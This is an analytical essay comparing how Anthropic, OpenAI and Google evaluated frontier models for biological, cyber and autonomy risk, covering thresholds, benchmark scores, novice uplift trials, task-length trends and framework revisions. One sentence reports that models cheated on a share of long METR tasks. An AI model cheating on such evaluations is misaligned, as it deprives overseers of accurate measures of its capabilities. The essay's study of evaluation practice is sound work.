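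Opus 4 differed from Sonnet 4 mostly in its performance on longer work. It did much better on multi-step biology tasks and gave people more help in a weapons-planning trial. Knowledge was still relevant. Specialists who questioned Opus 4 at length found its answers more accurate and complete in some areas, though still poor in others. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic's stated reason for the stronger safeguards as "continued improvements in CBRN-related knowledge and capabilities". Opus 4 may have improved in ways that the virology test and the weapons questions could not detect, because the virology test had become too easy for models and the grading of the weapons questions was very noisy.

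The flag came late partly because the measurement did. SecureBio published its results in April 2025, so nobody could have known in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro had overtaken the median virologist. But late measurement does not explain the whole delay. Anthropic already had the virology test when it assessed Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. It saw that the model had beaten the experts and still judged it "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, explaining that some routes to a weapon require specialised skill or tacit knowledge that standard biology benchmarks do not cover.

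Other developers have drawn the same distinction. In November 2026, Beam scored 61 percent on the human-pathogen test, the highest of the 13 open models and nearly double SecureBio's reference score for experts. Reflection AI nevertheless judged Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons to be only "Limited". The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion because it was about to release the model's weights, but it was right to caution that a high score does not establish that the model would improve anyone's laboratory work.

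Most plausibly, a model needed this knowledge before a developer would flag it, but the knowledge alone was not enough. By 2024, the best models knew enough virology for biology to be a serious concern. That helps explain why biology was an early candidate for a flag, but not why the flag came in May 2025 rather than with Claude Sonnet 3.5 the previous autumn. The time between those two models is longer than the time between OpenAI's biological and cyber flags.

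### Hacking is written down too

Cybersecurity, like biology, has a large literature. Security researchers publish software flaws, working exploits, tutorials and solutions to hacking challenges, and software itself is text that a model can learn from. A novice hacker, like a novice in biology, lacks knowledge and needs advice when an attempt fails. If learning from text made models dangerous in biology, it should have made them dangerous in cyber at about the same time, or sooner, since a hacker needs no laboratory.

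Google's record partly supports this objection. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored 81 percent of the virologists who took SecureBio's test, but it did not reach Google's alert threshold for CBRN. It did reach the one for cyber.

In biology, developers wanted to know whether a model could give a person useful advice, while in cyber they wanted to know whether it could break into systems itself. Anthropic tested Sonnet 3.7 on hacking challenges that the model had to solve on its own with standard attack tools, so a model that could explain every attack but not carry any out would have scored zero. Sonnet 3.7 solved 13 of the 23 easy challenges but only 4 of the 13 medium ones, so Anthropic did not test it on the hardest.

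Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) reflects the same difference, crediting models with "expert-level knowledge" in some areas of biology but only "undergraduate-level skills" in cybersecurity. In simulated networks of about 50 machines, models could not complete an attack unaided. Given purpose-built tools, they could follow simple instructions to reproduce something close to a well-known theft of personal data. The models evidently knew a good deal about attacks they could not yet carry out alone.

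OpenAI's three cyber benchmarks also required successful attacks. Anthropic's autonomy tests likewise measured whether the model could do the work, even though papers on machine learning are as available to a model as papers on virology. Sonnet 3.7 completed 23 percent of a set of hard software engineering tasks, below Anthropic's criterion of 50 percent.

This reply explains how a well-read model could approach the biological threshold while it was still far from the others. But it changes the argument by adding that developers counted advice as dangerous in biology, while in cyber they looked for the ability to carry out attacks. Anthropic could have tested advice in cyber too, since the worry it stated in February 2025 was that models might help unsophisticated attackers do more damage. A fair comparison would need a hacking version of the trial by Zhang and colleagues, in which novices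 answered questions about attacks with and without a model. If their scores also tripled, the early biological flag would owe more to what developers chose to test than to anything special about biology.

There was a reason for the choice, though. A model can carry out an entire hack on a computer, so it makes sense to test whether it succeeds. In biology, someone still has to do the laboratory work, even if a model answers virology questions correctly.

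## Did biology come first because a person carries out the long task?

If a person has to do the laboratory work, a model could be dangerous in biology without being able to finish a long task on its own. In the scenario that worries developers, a person works for weeks through many dependent steps and consults the model along the way. In most cyber and autonomy scenarios, the model has to complete all the steps itself, whether it is breaking into a network or doing a researcher's job. A model that gave good advice but started making mistakes after an hour of independent work would therefore reach the biological threshold first. In the earlier formula, c would be higher for biology because the model does less of the work.

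Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, comes close to stating this premise. The biosecurity experts Anthropic consulted thought that AI would add to CBRN risk mainly by helping with long processes over repeated interactions. In cyber, Anthropic was more worried that attackers of modest skill would run ordinary attacks in much greater numbers, and it thought the main barrier was automating them.

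The difference makes sense because one successful biological attack could be a catastrophe, even if it took months of human labour. Anthropic estimates that an ordinary cyberattack on a large company does millions or tens of millions of dollars in damage, so causing a disaster would take a great many of them. Attackers cannot scale up very far if each attack needs a person's constant attention. The contrast is weaker for a single attack on a target such as a power grid, because a patient team could supervise it from start to finish.

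### Fifty steps

Small differences in reliability at each step can greatly change a model's chance of finishing a long task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and errors occur independently. A model that gets each step right with probability p finishes the task with probability p⁵⁰, which is 36 percent if p is 98 percent and 78 percent if p is 99.5 percent. A tester who looked only at single steps would hardly notice the difference between the two models.

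If a person follows the 98 percent model's advice but notices and corrects three of every four errors, the pair goes wrong on 0.5 percent of steps instead of 2 percent, and so does as well as the better model alone. In general, if the person corrects a share d of the errors, the reliability per step rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

But the person also has to carry out the steps. If a novice botches one step in 20, the chance of finishing falls to about 6 percent, and perfect advice would raise it only to 8 percent.

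| Who does the work | Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 98% | 36% |
| Better model alone | 99.5% | 78% |
| First model, with a person who corrects three errors in four | 99.5% | 78% |
| The same pair, if the person also spoils one step in 20 | 94.5% | 6% |

The argument holds only if the person can both recognise bad advice and do the physical work, and if models are bad at catching their own mistakes. In practice, both people and models can retry a failed step. This is easier in cyber, because a failed command usually produces an error message at once, while a failed experiment may take days to show itself. The sums are only an illustration, but they show how a model could be a useful adviser well before it was a reliable agent.

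### Claude Opus 4 in the three domains

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in all three domains before flagging it for biological risk. If the argument is right, Opus 4 should have struggled wherever it had to finish a long task by itself.

In cyber and autonomy, the model has to carry out the long task itself. Anthropic considered its network challenges among the most informative tests of catastrophic cyber risk. In these, a model has to explore a network and exploit several machines in turn. Opus 4 solved two of the four, including the first that any Claude model had solved without special tools. On web applications, it solved all 11 easy challenges, one of the two medium ones and neither of the two hard ones.

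Across the five categories for which Anthropic gave scores, Opus 4 solved 23 of 29 easy challenges, 5 of 15 medium ones and 3 of 14 hard ones. Anthropic roughly estimates that an easy challenge takes a person less than an hour and a half, a medium one up to four hours, and a hard one much longer. Success fell steeply as the challenges got longer, but length was probably not the only reason, because longer challenges also demand rarer skills.

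Anthropic tested Opus 4's autonomy on 42 real software problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour. The threshold was solving more than half, and Opus 4 solved 16.6 on average. On a set of small research projects modelled on Anthropic's own work, it scored 0.355 against a threshold of 0.6. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, had scored higher, at 0.440, possibly because Anthropic had tuned the prompts to it. Four staff members also each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4 on their own research tasks, and none thought it could replace a junior researcher.

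Opus 4 did better on compact problems where it could try something, see the result and try again. It made one piece of numerical code run about 73 times faster, an Anthropic record. But when it had to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, it passed 64 percent of the basic tests and 9 percent of the advanced ones; the threshold was 90 percent.

| Domain | Test | Opus 4's score | Bar | Scoring |
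|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Network challenges | 2 of 4 | None set | Any success in 30 attempts |
| Cyber | Hard web challenges | 0 of 2 | None set | Any success in 30 attempts |
| Autonomy | Hard software tasks | 16.6 of 42 | More than 21 | Average of 10 runs |
| Autonomy | Research projects | 0.355 | 0.6 | Weighted average |
| Autonomy | Could it replace a junior researcher? | 0 of 4 said yes | Half | Staff survey |
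| Biology | First multi-step virology task | 0.83 | Below 0.5 rules out, above 0.8 rules in | Best of 5 attempts |
| Biology | Second multi-step virology task | 0.72 | Below 0.5 rules out, above 0.8 rules in | Success within 5 attempts |

These scores are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted a cyber challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts, but averaged the software scores over all attempts. A model that succeeds on one attempt in 20 has a 79 percent chance of solving a cyber challenge under this rule. The rule is a generous measure of a model's ability to attack alone, because failed attempts might alert the target. Opus 4 would have looked further from that ability if Anthropic had averaged the cyber scores too.

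The results were different when a person did the work with a model's help. Anthropic had people spend up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those with only basic internet resources. Every plan still contained critical errors, and participants didn't have to carry out their plans.

### Better agents and higher cyber scores

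If difficulty with long tasks held back models' cyber scores, those scores should have risen once models got better at such tasks. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's scores on capture-the-flag challenges did rise, from 27 percent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first OpenAI model trained to keep working on one task across several context windows (a context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once). OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists the model's ability to handle long tasks as one of the main causes of its higher cyber scores. Hackers often have to try many routes, and their commands can print so much text that a model's window soon fills up, so a model that cannot continue past that point loses track of the task. Fouad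 Matin of OpenAI told Axios, in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), that the ability to work for extended periods was the "forcing function" for the risk, but that defenders could easily catch the brute-force attacks this made possible.

The model's results in simulated networks also improved. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four of the older scenarios for which OpenAI gives results, all of which GPT-5 had failed. It also passed two of four new scenarios and part of a third. It failed the most sophisticated one, which required it to control a remote machine over an unstable connection and then gain higher privileges on it.

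OpenAI nonetheless decided against a cyber flag because the model still made too many mistakes. It said that even occasional mistakes, if they formed a consistent pattern, were incompatible with attacks at scale. The reasoning is much the same as in the 50-step example. OpenAI raised the flag about three months later, when GPT-5.3-Codex met the company's standard for consistency.

Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, complicate this account. Irregular found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about as good at hacking as GPT-5, or slightly worse. Both models solved 17 of 18 easy challenges. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of 17 medium challenges, compared with 11 for GPT-5, and none of the 6 hard ones, compared with 1 for GPT-5. Irregular did not make full use of the feature that lets the model continue across context windows. That could explain why it didn't find the improvement OpenAI reported,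 which would support OpenAI's view that long tasks were the key. But Irregular also used different challenges, so its result might instead mean that OpenAI's tests exaggerated the improvement.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the ability to complete long tasks more generally. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. In the earlier arithmetic, the 98 percent model has an even chance of finishing 34 steps and the 99.5 percent model has an even chance of finishing 138, so cutting the error rate to a quarter makes the horizon about four times as long.

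According to results OpenAI published, METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 15 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's at 2 hours 42 minutes, with wide and overlapping margins of error. The horizon rose by a fifth while the capture-the-flag score nearly tripled. METR tried the feature for continuing across context windows and saw no significant benefit in the time it had. Models in general did not suddenly learn to do long tasks that autumn, so the gain from longer work may have been particular to hacking, where a model has to read a lot of output, or to the way OpenAI ran its own tests.

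They have improved steadily since. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. According to Faisal's summary in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 15 times the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a year earlier, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because METR has since added longer tasks.

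The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. According to Metavert, reviewers also threw out at least 16 percent of the successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours because the models had cheated.

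Equal multiples of a time horizon do not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises with length. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All of the growth since GPT-5 has been in the harder range, above 30 minutes.

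The cyber flags of 2026 fit this trend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Mythos, the first model that Anthropic flagged for cyber risk, was also the first to complete the attack. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30 percent success rate would mean that Mythos completed each step about 96 percent of the time. Halving its error rate per step would raise the overall success rate to about 55 percent, so a model can go from unreliable to fairly reliable at such attacks quite quickly.

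Cyber and autonomy both require long tasks, so task length alone does not explain why autonomy came later. A likely reason is that research also takes judgment. Hacking challenges have clear answers, so developers can train models on thousands of them and check the results automatically. They cannot check a choice of research direction that way. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations models designed for them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, OpenAI flagged GPT-6.2 Astra for self-improvement three days before METR published these findings, so a lack of judgment evidently did not keep a model below OpenAI's threshold.

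### Biology tests without a person

The argument explains the late cyber flags fairly well, but it explains the early biological flag less well, because Opus 4's clearest gains in biology came on long tasks that it did by itself.

Anthropic had worked with SecureBio, Deloitte and another contractor on two multi-step virology tasks. A model with access to tools had to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols, and it had to get every part right. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a score below 0.5 ruled out the capability that called for ASL-3, a score above 0.8 ruled it in, and anything between called for more testing. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task, above the upper threshold, and 0.72 on the second, between the two. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without a flag, scored 0.55 and 0.635.

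Opus 4 had barely improved on the knowledge tests, so what set it apart was its ability to carry a task through. Under the argument, a model could pose a biological risk without that ability. OpenAI also gave its first biological flag to ChatGPT agent, a product that works through tasks on a computer. These two cases make it hard to argue that biology came first because models could not yet do long tasks. They do not prove that a model had to be an agent to be flagged, and OpenAI soon gave gpt-5-thinking the same rating.

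A reasonable reply is that each virology task covered only part of the process, and a person would still have to join the parts and do the physical work. On that view, Opus 4 was becoming able to complete single steps of the biological process, while cyber and autonomy tests required a model to complete most of the steps in a task. Its gains also came mainly from the design portion of the virology tasks rather than the laboratory protocols. So it may have become a better assistant without becoming able to replace anyone.

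Other results support this more modest reading. Anthropic also gave Opus 4 six computational biology tasks that required long reasoning, specialised software and large databases. It scored clearly below the cutoff for ruling out a danger on four of them. These tasks belonged to a higher threshold, for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, so the low scores did not count against the flag. They do indicate that Opus 4 could not yet do long biological work in general. Some of its better scores on the other tasks are also suspect, because models could find the answers in published papers or recall them from training instead of working them out. On a separate design test from SecureBio, every model could meet one or the other of two main requirements, but none could meet both at once.

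### Novices in the laboratory

The argument also depends on the person, because a model that only advises is dangerous only if people can turn its advice into finished work. The best evidence so far is that novices mostly could not do this in 2025.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. Active Site, a research organisation formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran it in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the usual safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

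The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five laboratory tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who did not know each participant's group assessed the results.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the people with models (5.2 percent) and five of those without (6.6 percent) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models did not significantly raise the success rate on any individual task either.

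Several secondary results were more favourable to the models:

- On cell culture, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded and 55.3 percent of those without, just short of statistical significance. Among the participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, which was significant.
- People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.
- Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.
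- After combining the data from all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62.

The trial was also too small, given how few people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish. At the much lower actual rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a rise from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. A modest benefit is therefore still possible, but a very large one is unlikely. By contrast, models more than tripled novices' accuracy on written questions in the trial by Zhang and colleagues.

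The molecular cloning task helps explain why the models helped so little. Participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents, and the models often gave wrong answers. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. In terms of the 50-step example, they caught few of the model's errors, because someone who knows little about cloning can't easily tell a wrong reagent from a right one.

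Poor manual skill doesn't fully explain the novices' difficulties either. Cell culture depends heavily on tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet novices did much better at it than Hong and colleagues had expected. Participants with and without access to models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, those with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

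Some of this might change with practice. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded an image, which is an obvious way to ask about a culture or an unfamiliar machine. But people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have been enough. In other respects, the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous process.

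Two smaller studies add little. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a harmless three-day task with bacteria to ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. Five had OpenAI's o1 and five had only the internet. Three people in the o1 group and one in the internet group completed the task on their first attempt. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the internet group but mentions only one additional success, which would make two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the results do not measure what people could do without expert help. Anthropic has also run a pilot, which Hong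 and colleagues list among the few earlier hands-on studies, all of them small or short.

An earlier version of the Los Alamos study used a ChatGPT model that could also handle audio and video. The model kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, a failure in the lab that no written test would reveal. The problem went away with o1, but users then complained that its long answers slowed the work down.

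All these trials tested novices, and people with some training may benefit more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes limited tacit knowledge and laboratory skill as significant barriers for non-experts, but notes that the benefit may depend on the user's expertise. The argument requires the person to carry out steps correctly and recognise bad advice, and someone who already works in a laboratory would do both better. But Anthropic's flag was about people with a basic scientific or technical education, and the participants in the Active Site trial roughly fit that description.

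Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had the results of that trial when it raised its first biological flag. Both could reasonably have expected a person to make up for a model's weakness at long tasks. The forecasters surveyed by Hong and colleagues did, predicting that 27 percent of people with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 percent of those without. This expectation may have led the companies to raise the flags earlier, but in the laboratory, the novices limited performance at least as much as the models did.

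## Was the line set lower for biology than for cyber and autonomy?

A developer that sets a low threshold in one domain will tend to flag that domain early, even if its models are no more dangerous there than elsewhere. In the earlier formula, T would be lower for biology. The companies publish their thresholds, so this explanation is easier to check than most.

The table gives each company's lowest threshold in each domain in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI were using this wording when they flagged models for biological risk. Google adopted its wording in September, after both had done so.

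| Company | Domain | Who gets help | What the model must do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Give meaningful help that enables the novice to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI | Cyber | Not specified | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating them | "Existing" bottlenecks, no date |
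| OpenAI | Self-improvement | Every OpenAI researcher | Be worth a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
| Anthropic | CBRN | People with a basic technical background | Help significantly with obtaining, making or deploying a weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
| Anthropic | Cyber | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Anthropic | AI research | Nobody | Do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher | That researcher |
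| Google | CBRN | Attackers with low to medium resources | Add to the expected harm, at a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Google | Cyber | Not specified | Add to the expected harm, at a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Google | AI research | Not specified | Have already sped up AI progress substantially | Historical rates |

A model can reach any of these biology thresholds without acting autonomously. OpenAI's threshold can be met with a known threat, so the model need not contribute a new idea either. Anthropic assumes a person who has funding and up to a year to work, but no specialist knowledge at the start. Its summary of the threshold concerns people who create or obtain a weapon and deploy it, but the detailed version in the appendix uses "or" instead of "and". If the appendix is read literally, significant help with one stage would be enough.

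OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on whether a model removes a bottleneck to attacks, rather than on whom it helps. OpenAI gives two examples: automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, and automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Coaching thousands of beginners might also qualify, but OpenAI's three cyber benchmarks all required the model to carry out attacks itself.

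Either example would be enough under the written threshold, but in practice OpenAI required success on all three benchmarks. On a literal reading, GPT-5.2-Codex might have qualified in December by finding and exploiting flaws, seven weeks before OpenAI first flagged a model for cyber risk. One outside critic was moderately worried about the company's thresholds, especially in cyber, and pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against a misaligned model.

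The autonomy thresholds are demanding, and they differ between companies more than the biology and cyber thresholds do. Anthropic's requires that a model could replace a person. OpenAI's requires that it could help one, as in biology, but the person is already a professional AI researcher and the help has to be as valuable as having a skilled colleague. Google's first threshold requires that a model has already been used to speed up AI progress, so a flag would almost by definition come late, after the speed-up has happened. Its second is for a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost.

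### Swapping the thresholds

OpenAI's framework contains good evidence that the threshold was lower for biology, at least in terms of what a model had to do. One way for a model to reach Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two biology thresholds, is to operate tools and equipment and complete the whole process of making a dangerous agent without human intervention. In cyber, carrying out a whole operation automatically is enough for the lower threshold, High.

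If OpenAI had required the same degree of automation for a first flag in biology as in cyber, cyber would have been flagged first, in February 2026. ChatGPT agent would not have received a biological flag in July 2025, and neither would GPT-6 Astra more than a year later, since it passed none of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology.

The opposite swap would give cyber a threshold like biology's, based on useful help to a novice. Anthropic used a working definition close to this in its system card for Claude Opus 4, where "ASL-3" in cyber meant substantial uplift to unsophisticated attackers or greater reach for elite ones. It concluded that the model did not have catastrophically risky cyber capabilities.

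Some of Anthropic's reasoning nonetheless suggests that Opus 4 could have reached a threshold based only on help to novices. Anthropic explained that attackers can test attacks on web applications locally and lose little when they fail, so a model with only moderate success rates could give meaningful help, particularly to novices who struggle to interpret the output of scanning tools. Opus 4 solved 12 of the 15 web challenges. But Anthropic treated web attacks mainly as a sign of lesser dangers such as ransomware, so it would have had good reason not to flag a model for them.

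Swapping the wording in these ways could have reversed the order of the flags at OpenAI. But full automation is harder in biology, because it takes laboratory machinery that few people have. Requiring it would therefore delay a biological flag for reasons that have little to do with how much the model knows or how well it plans.

### No cyber threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic stated in the same system card that its policy had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities "at any ASL level", so there was no cyber wording to compare with the biology wording. Anthropic would have had to amend the policy or act outside it to put a model under ASL-3 for its cyber capabilities.

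Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that might need stronger safeguards, but did not yet consider the right threshold or safeguards clear. It promised to consult experts and to consider giving users different levels of access or releasing models in phases. The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 followed that approach. The cyber capability Anthropic had said it would watch was more advanced than helping a novice. It included finding new chains of software flaws, writing complex malware and running large, hard-to-detect intrusions.

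The lack of a formal cyber threshold probably didn't determine the outcome in May 2025, since Anthropic had not found Opus 4's cyber results alarming even by its informal definition. It matters more for the models released over the following year.

### The thresholds moved

Anthropic's autonomy threshold also rose. Under its original policy of September 2023, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint that led only to more testing and faster preparation. It explained that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, would not require ASL-3. It added the threshold for AI research in the same revision.

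OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it split up its single "model autonomy" category. It kept self-improvement as a tracked risk and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of research topics, because it thought the scenarios for harm were not yet mature enough. By the time of the first biological flags, neither company would flag a model for a general ability to act alone unless it was good at AI research in particular.

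Anthropic then raised the research threshold. In May 2025, a model could reach it by doing the job of one entry-level researcher. Under the July 2026 policy, the threshold is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation could plausibly explain. Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold has been difficult to define and that an earlier, easier one might be sensible.

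On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that the entry-level threshold was increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. It said this was because one company's precautions cannot keep the whole industry's risk low. Despite the timing, there is no evidence that it was trying to avoid a flag. The new policy also has a threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, which covers some of what the entry-level threshold covered. Still, if Anthropic had kept the 2025 wording, it might have had to flag autonomy before November 2026.

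The biology threshold changed much less. The July 2026 version still concerns help to people with a basic technical background, but it now covers only chemical and biological weapons and requires a serious potential for catastrophic damage. Cyber still has no threshold. Policy changes therefore delayed the autonomy flag more than the other two.

OpenAI's wording may change as well. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its framework after Astra came close to the Critical cyber threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that threshold and described the standard as finding and exploiting unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". The wording in the 2025 framework is "without human intervention", which is stricter if taken literally. OpenAI may only have wanted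 plainer language, but a reader could draw the line in different places depending on which version they used.

### What the model has to beat

A threshold based on uplift also depends on the date used for comparison. For biology, OpenAI compares against 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so everything that chatbots have added since then counts towards the threshold. Anthropic compares against 2023, when people could already use early chatbots.

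A developer could see the same model as a serious danger or a minor update, depending on what it compares the model with. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 percent of novices can do a task with the tools of 2021, 15 percent with those of 2023, 25 percent with last year's models and 30 percent with a new one. The new model triples the success rate compared with 2021 and doubles it compared with 2023, but raises it by only a fifth compared with last year's models.

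OpenAI's cyber threshold refers to "existing" bottlenecks without giving a date. The threshold rises with every release if "existing" means on the day of the test, but not if it means in 2021. OpenAI does mention 2021 elsewhere as an example of a baseline for all its categories, but only for deciding which risks to track.

The 2024 baseline for self-improvement makes that threshold higher, because OpenAI's researchers were already using AI tools by then and whatever they had gained from earlier models does not count. If OpenAI had used 2024 as the baseline for biology too, ChatGPT agent would have had to offer a novice meaningfully more than 2024's chatbots did.

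It is harder to tell how much the dates affected the 2025 decisions. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice and mainly clarifies the concept. In its weapons-planning trial, the comparison group simply had basic internet resources. The dates probably matter more for how long a flag lasts. With a fixed baseline, better public tools never give the developer a reason to withdraw a biological flag, even if a new model adds almost nothing to what people can already get elsewhere.

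### Google changed its definition

Google's revision of its framework is something like a natural experiment. Google could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN threshold. It then revised the framework, and under the new version Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold.

Gemini 3 Pro was not weaker than Deep Think on the biology tests for which Google gave results. It did better on questions about molecular cloning, and its score on the Virology Capabilities Test was not significantly different. Google instead pointed to its new framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Google now tried to estimate how much additional harm would result from a model, after previously looking mainly at what the model could do.

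This is good evidence that how a threshold is defined can determine whether a model is flagged. A model can know as much biology as its predecessor, or more, and still fall below the threshold if the developer starts judging models by what an attacker would actually achieve with them.

But this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the definition, because Google published no assessment of the same model under both frameworks. The evidence had also changed. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google considered early results from Active Site's laboratory trial, in which models gave novices little measurable advantage. Outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro could save trained users time but was of minimal and sometimes negative value to people with less training. Findings like these lower the estimate of c and would have counted against a warning under the old definition as well.

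Google's reversal on Deep Think is even weaker evidence. Google attributed it to "subsequent analysis", without saying whether the new definition contributed. Google also kept its CBRN safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, so the change in status made less practical difference than it might seem.

The cyber alert remained after the revision, which suggests that Google did not simply make every threshold harder to reach. But cyber scores had also risen a great deal, so the alert could have remained even if the cyber threshold had been raised. The new framework uses almost the same wording for CBRN and cyber. Both thresholds concern additional expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Once Google used similar wording for both, only cyber had an active alert. This would be expected if biology had been flagged first elsewhere because of a lower threshold,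 although the evidence comes from one model at one company, and the alerts are not the thresholds themselves.

None of this shows that the old definition was wrong, or that Anthropic and OpenAI should have used the new one in 2025. A definition based on expected harm gives fewer false alarms than one based on capability, but it warns later and depends on estimates that may be poor.

### Can a lower threshold be right?

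Developers could reasonably reply that biology deserves a lower threshold because the harm could be greater. A small increase in the chance of a pandemic may matter more than a large increase in ordinary hacking. OpenAI warns that a novel agent of the most dangerous kind could kill millions of people, with few measures available to protect society. Developers could also point to Google's view that defences against some CBRN threats are difficult to build, while automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from cyberattacks.

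The argument is sound as far as it goes, but severity is only part of the calculation. Suppose attackers make n attempts a year, a model raises the chance that each succeeds by Δp, and each success does damage L. The extra expected harm is then

n × Δp × L

If a biological attack does 10,000 units of damage and there are 10 attempts a year, raising the success rate by one percentage point adds 1,000 units. If a cyberattack does one unit of damage and there are 100,000 attempts, the same rise also adds 1,000 units. A developer that cared only about expected harm would then set the same threshold for both. (A model may also increase n by making more people willing to try.)

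Anthropic estimates the direct cost of cyberattacks at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Adding $200 billion a year, which would be severe harm by OpenAI's definition, would raise the total by 20 percent under the higher estimate and triple it under the lower one. A 20 percent increase does not require a model that can attack a power grid, or even one that is better than a good human hacker. So the greater severity of biological harm can justify a low threshold in biology, but it does not justify a high one in cyber.

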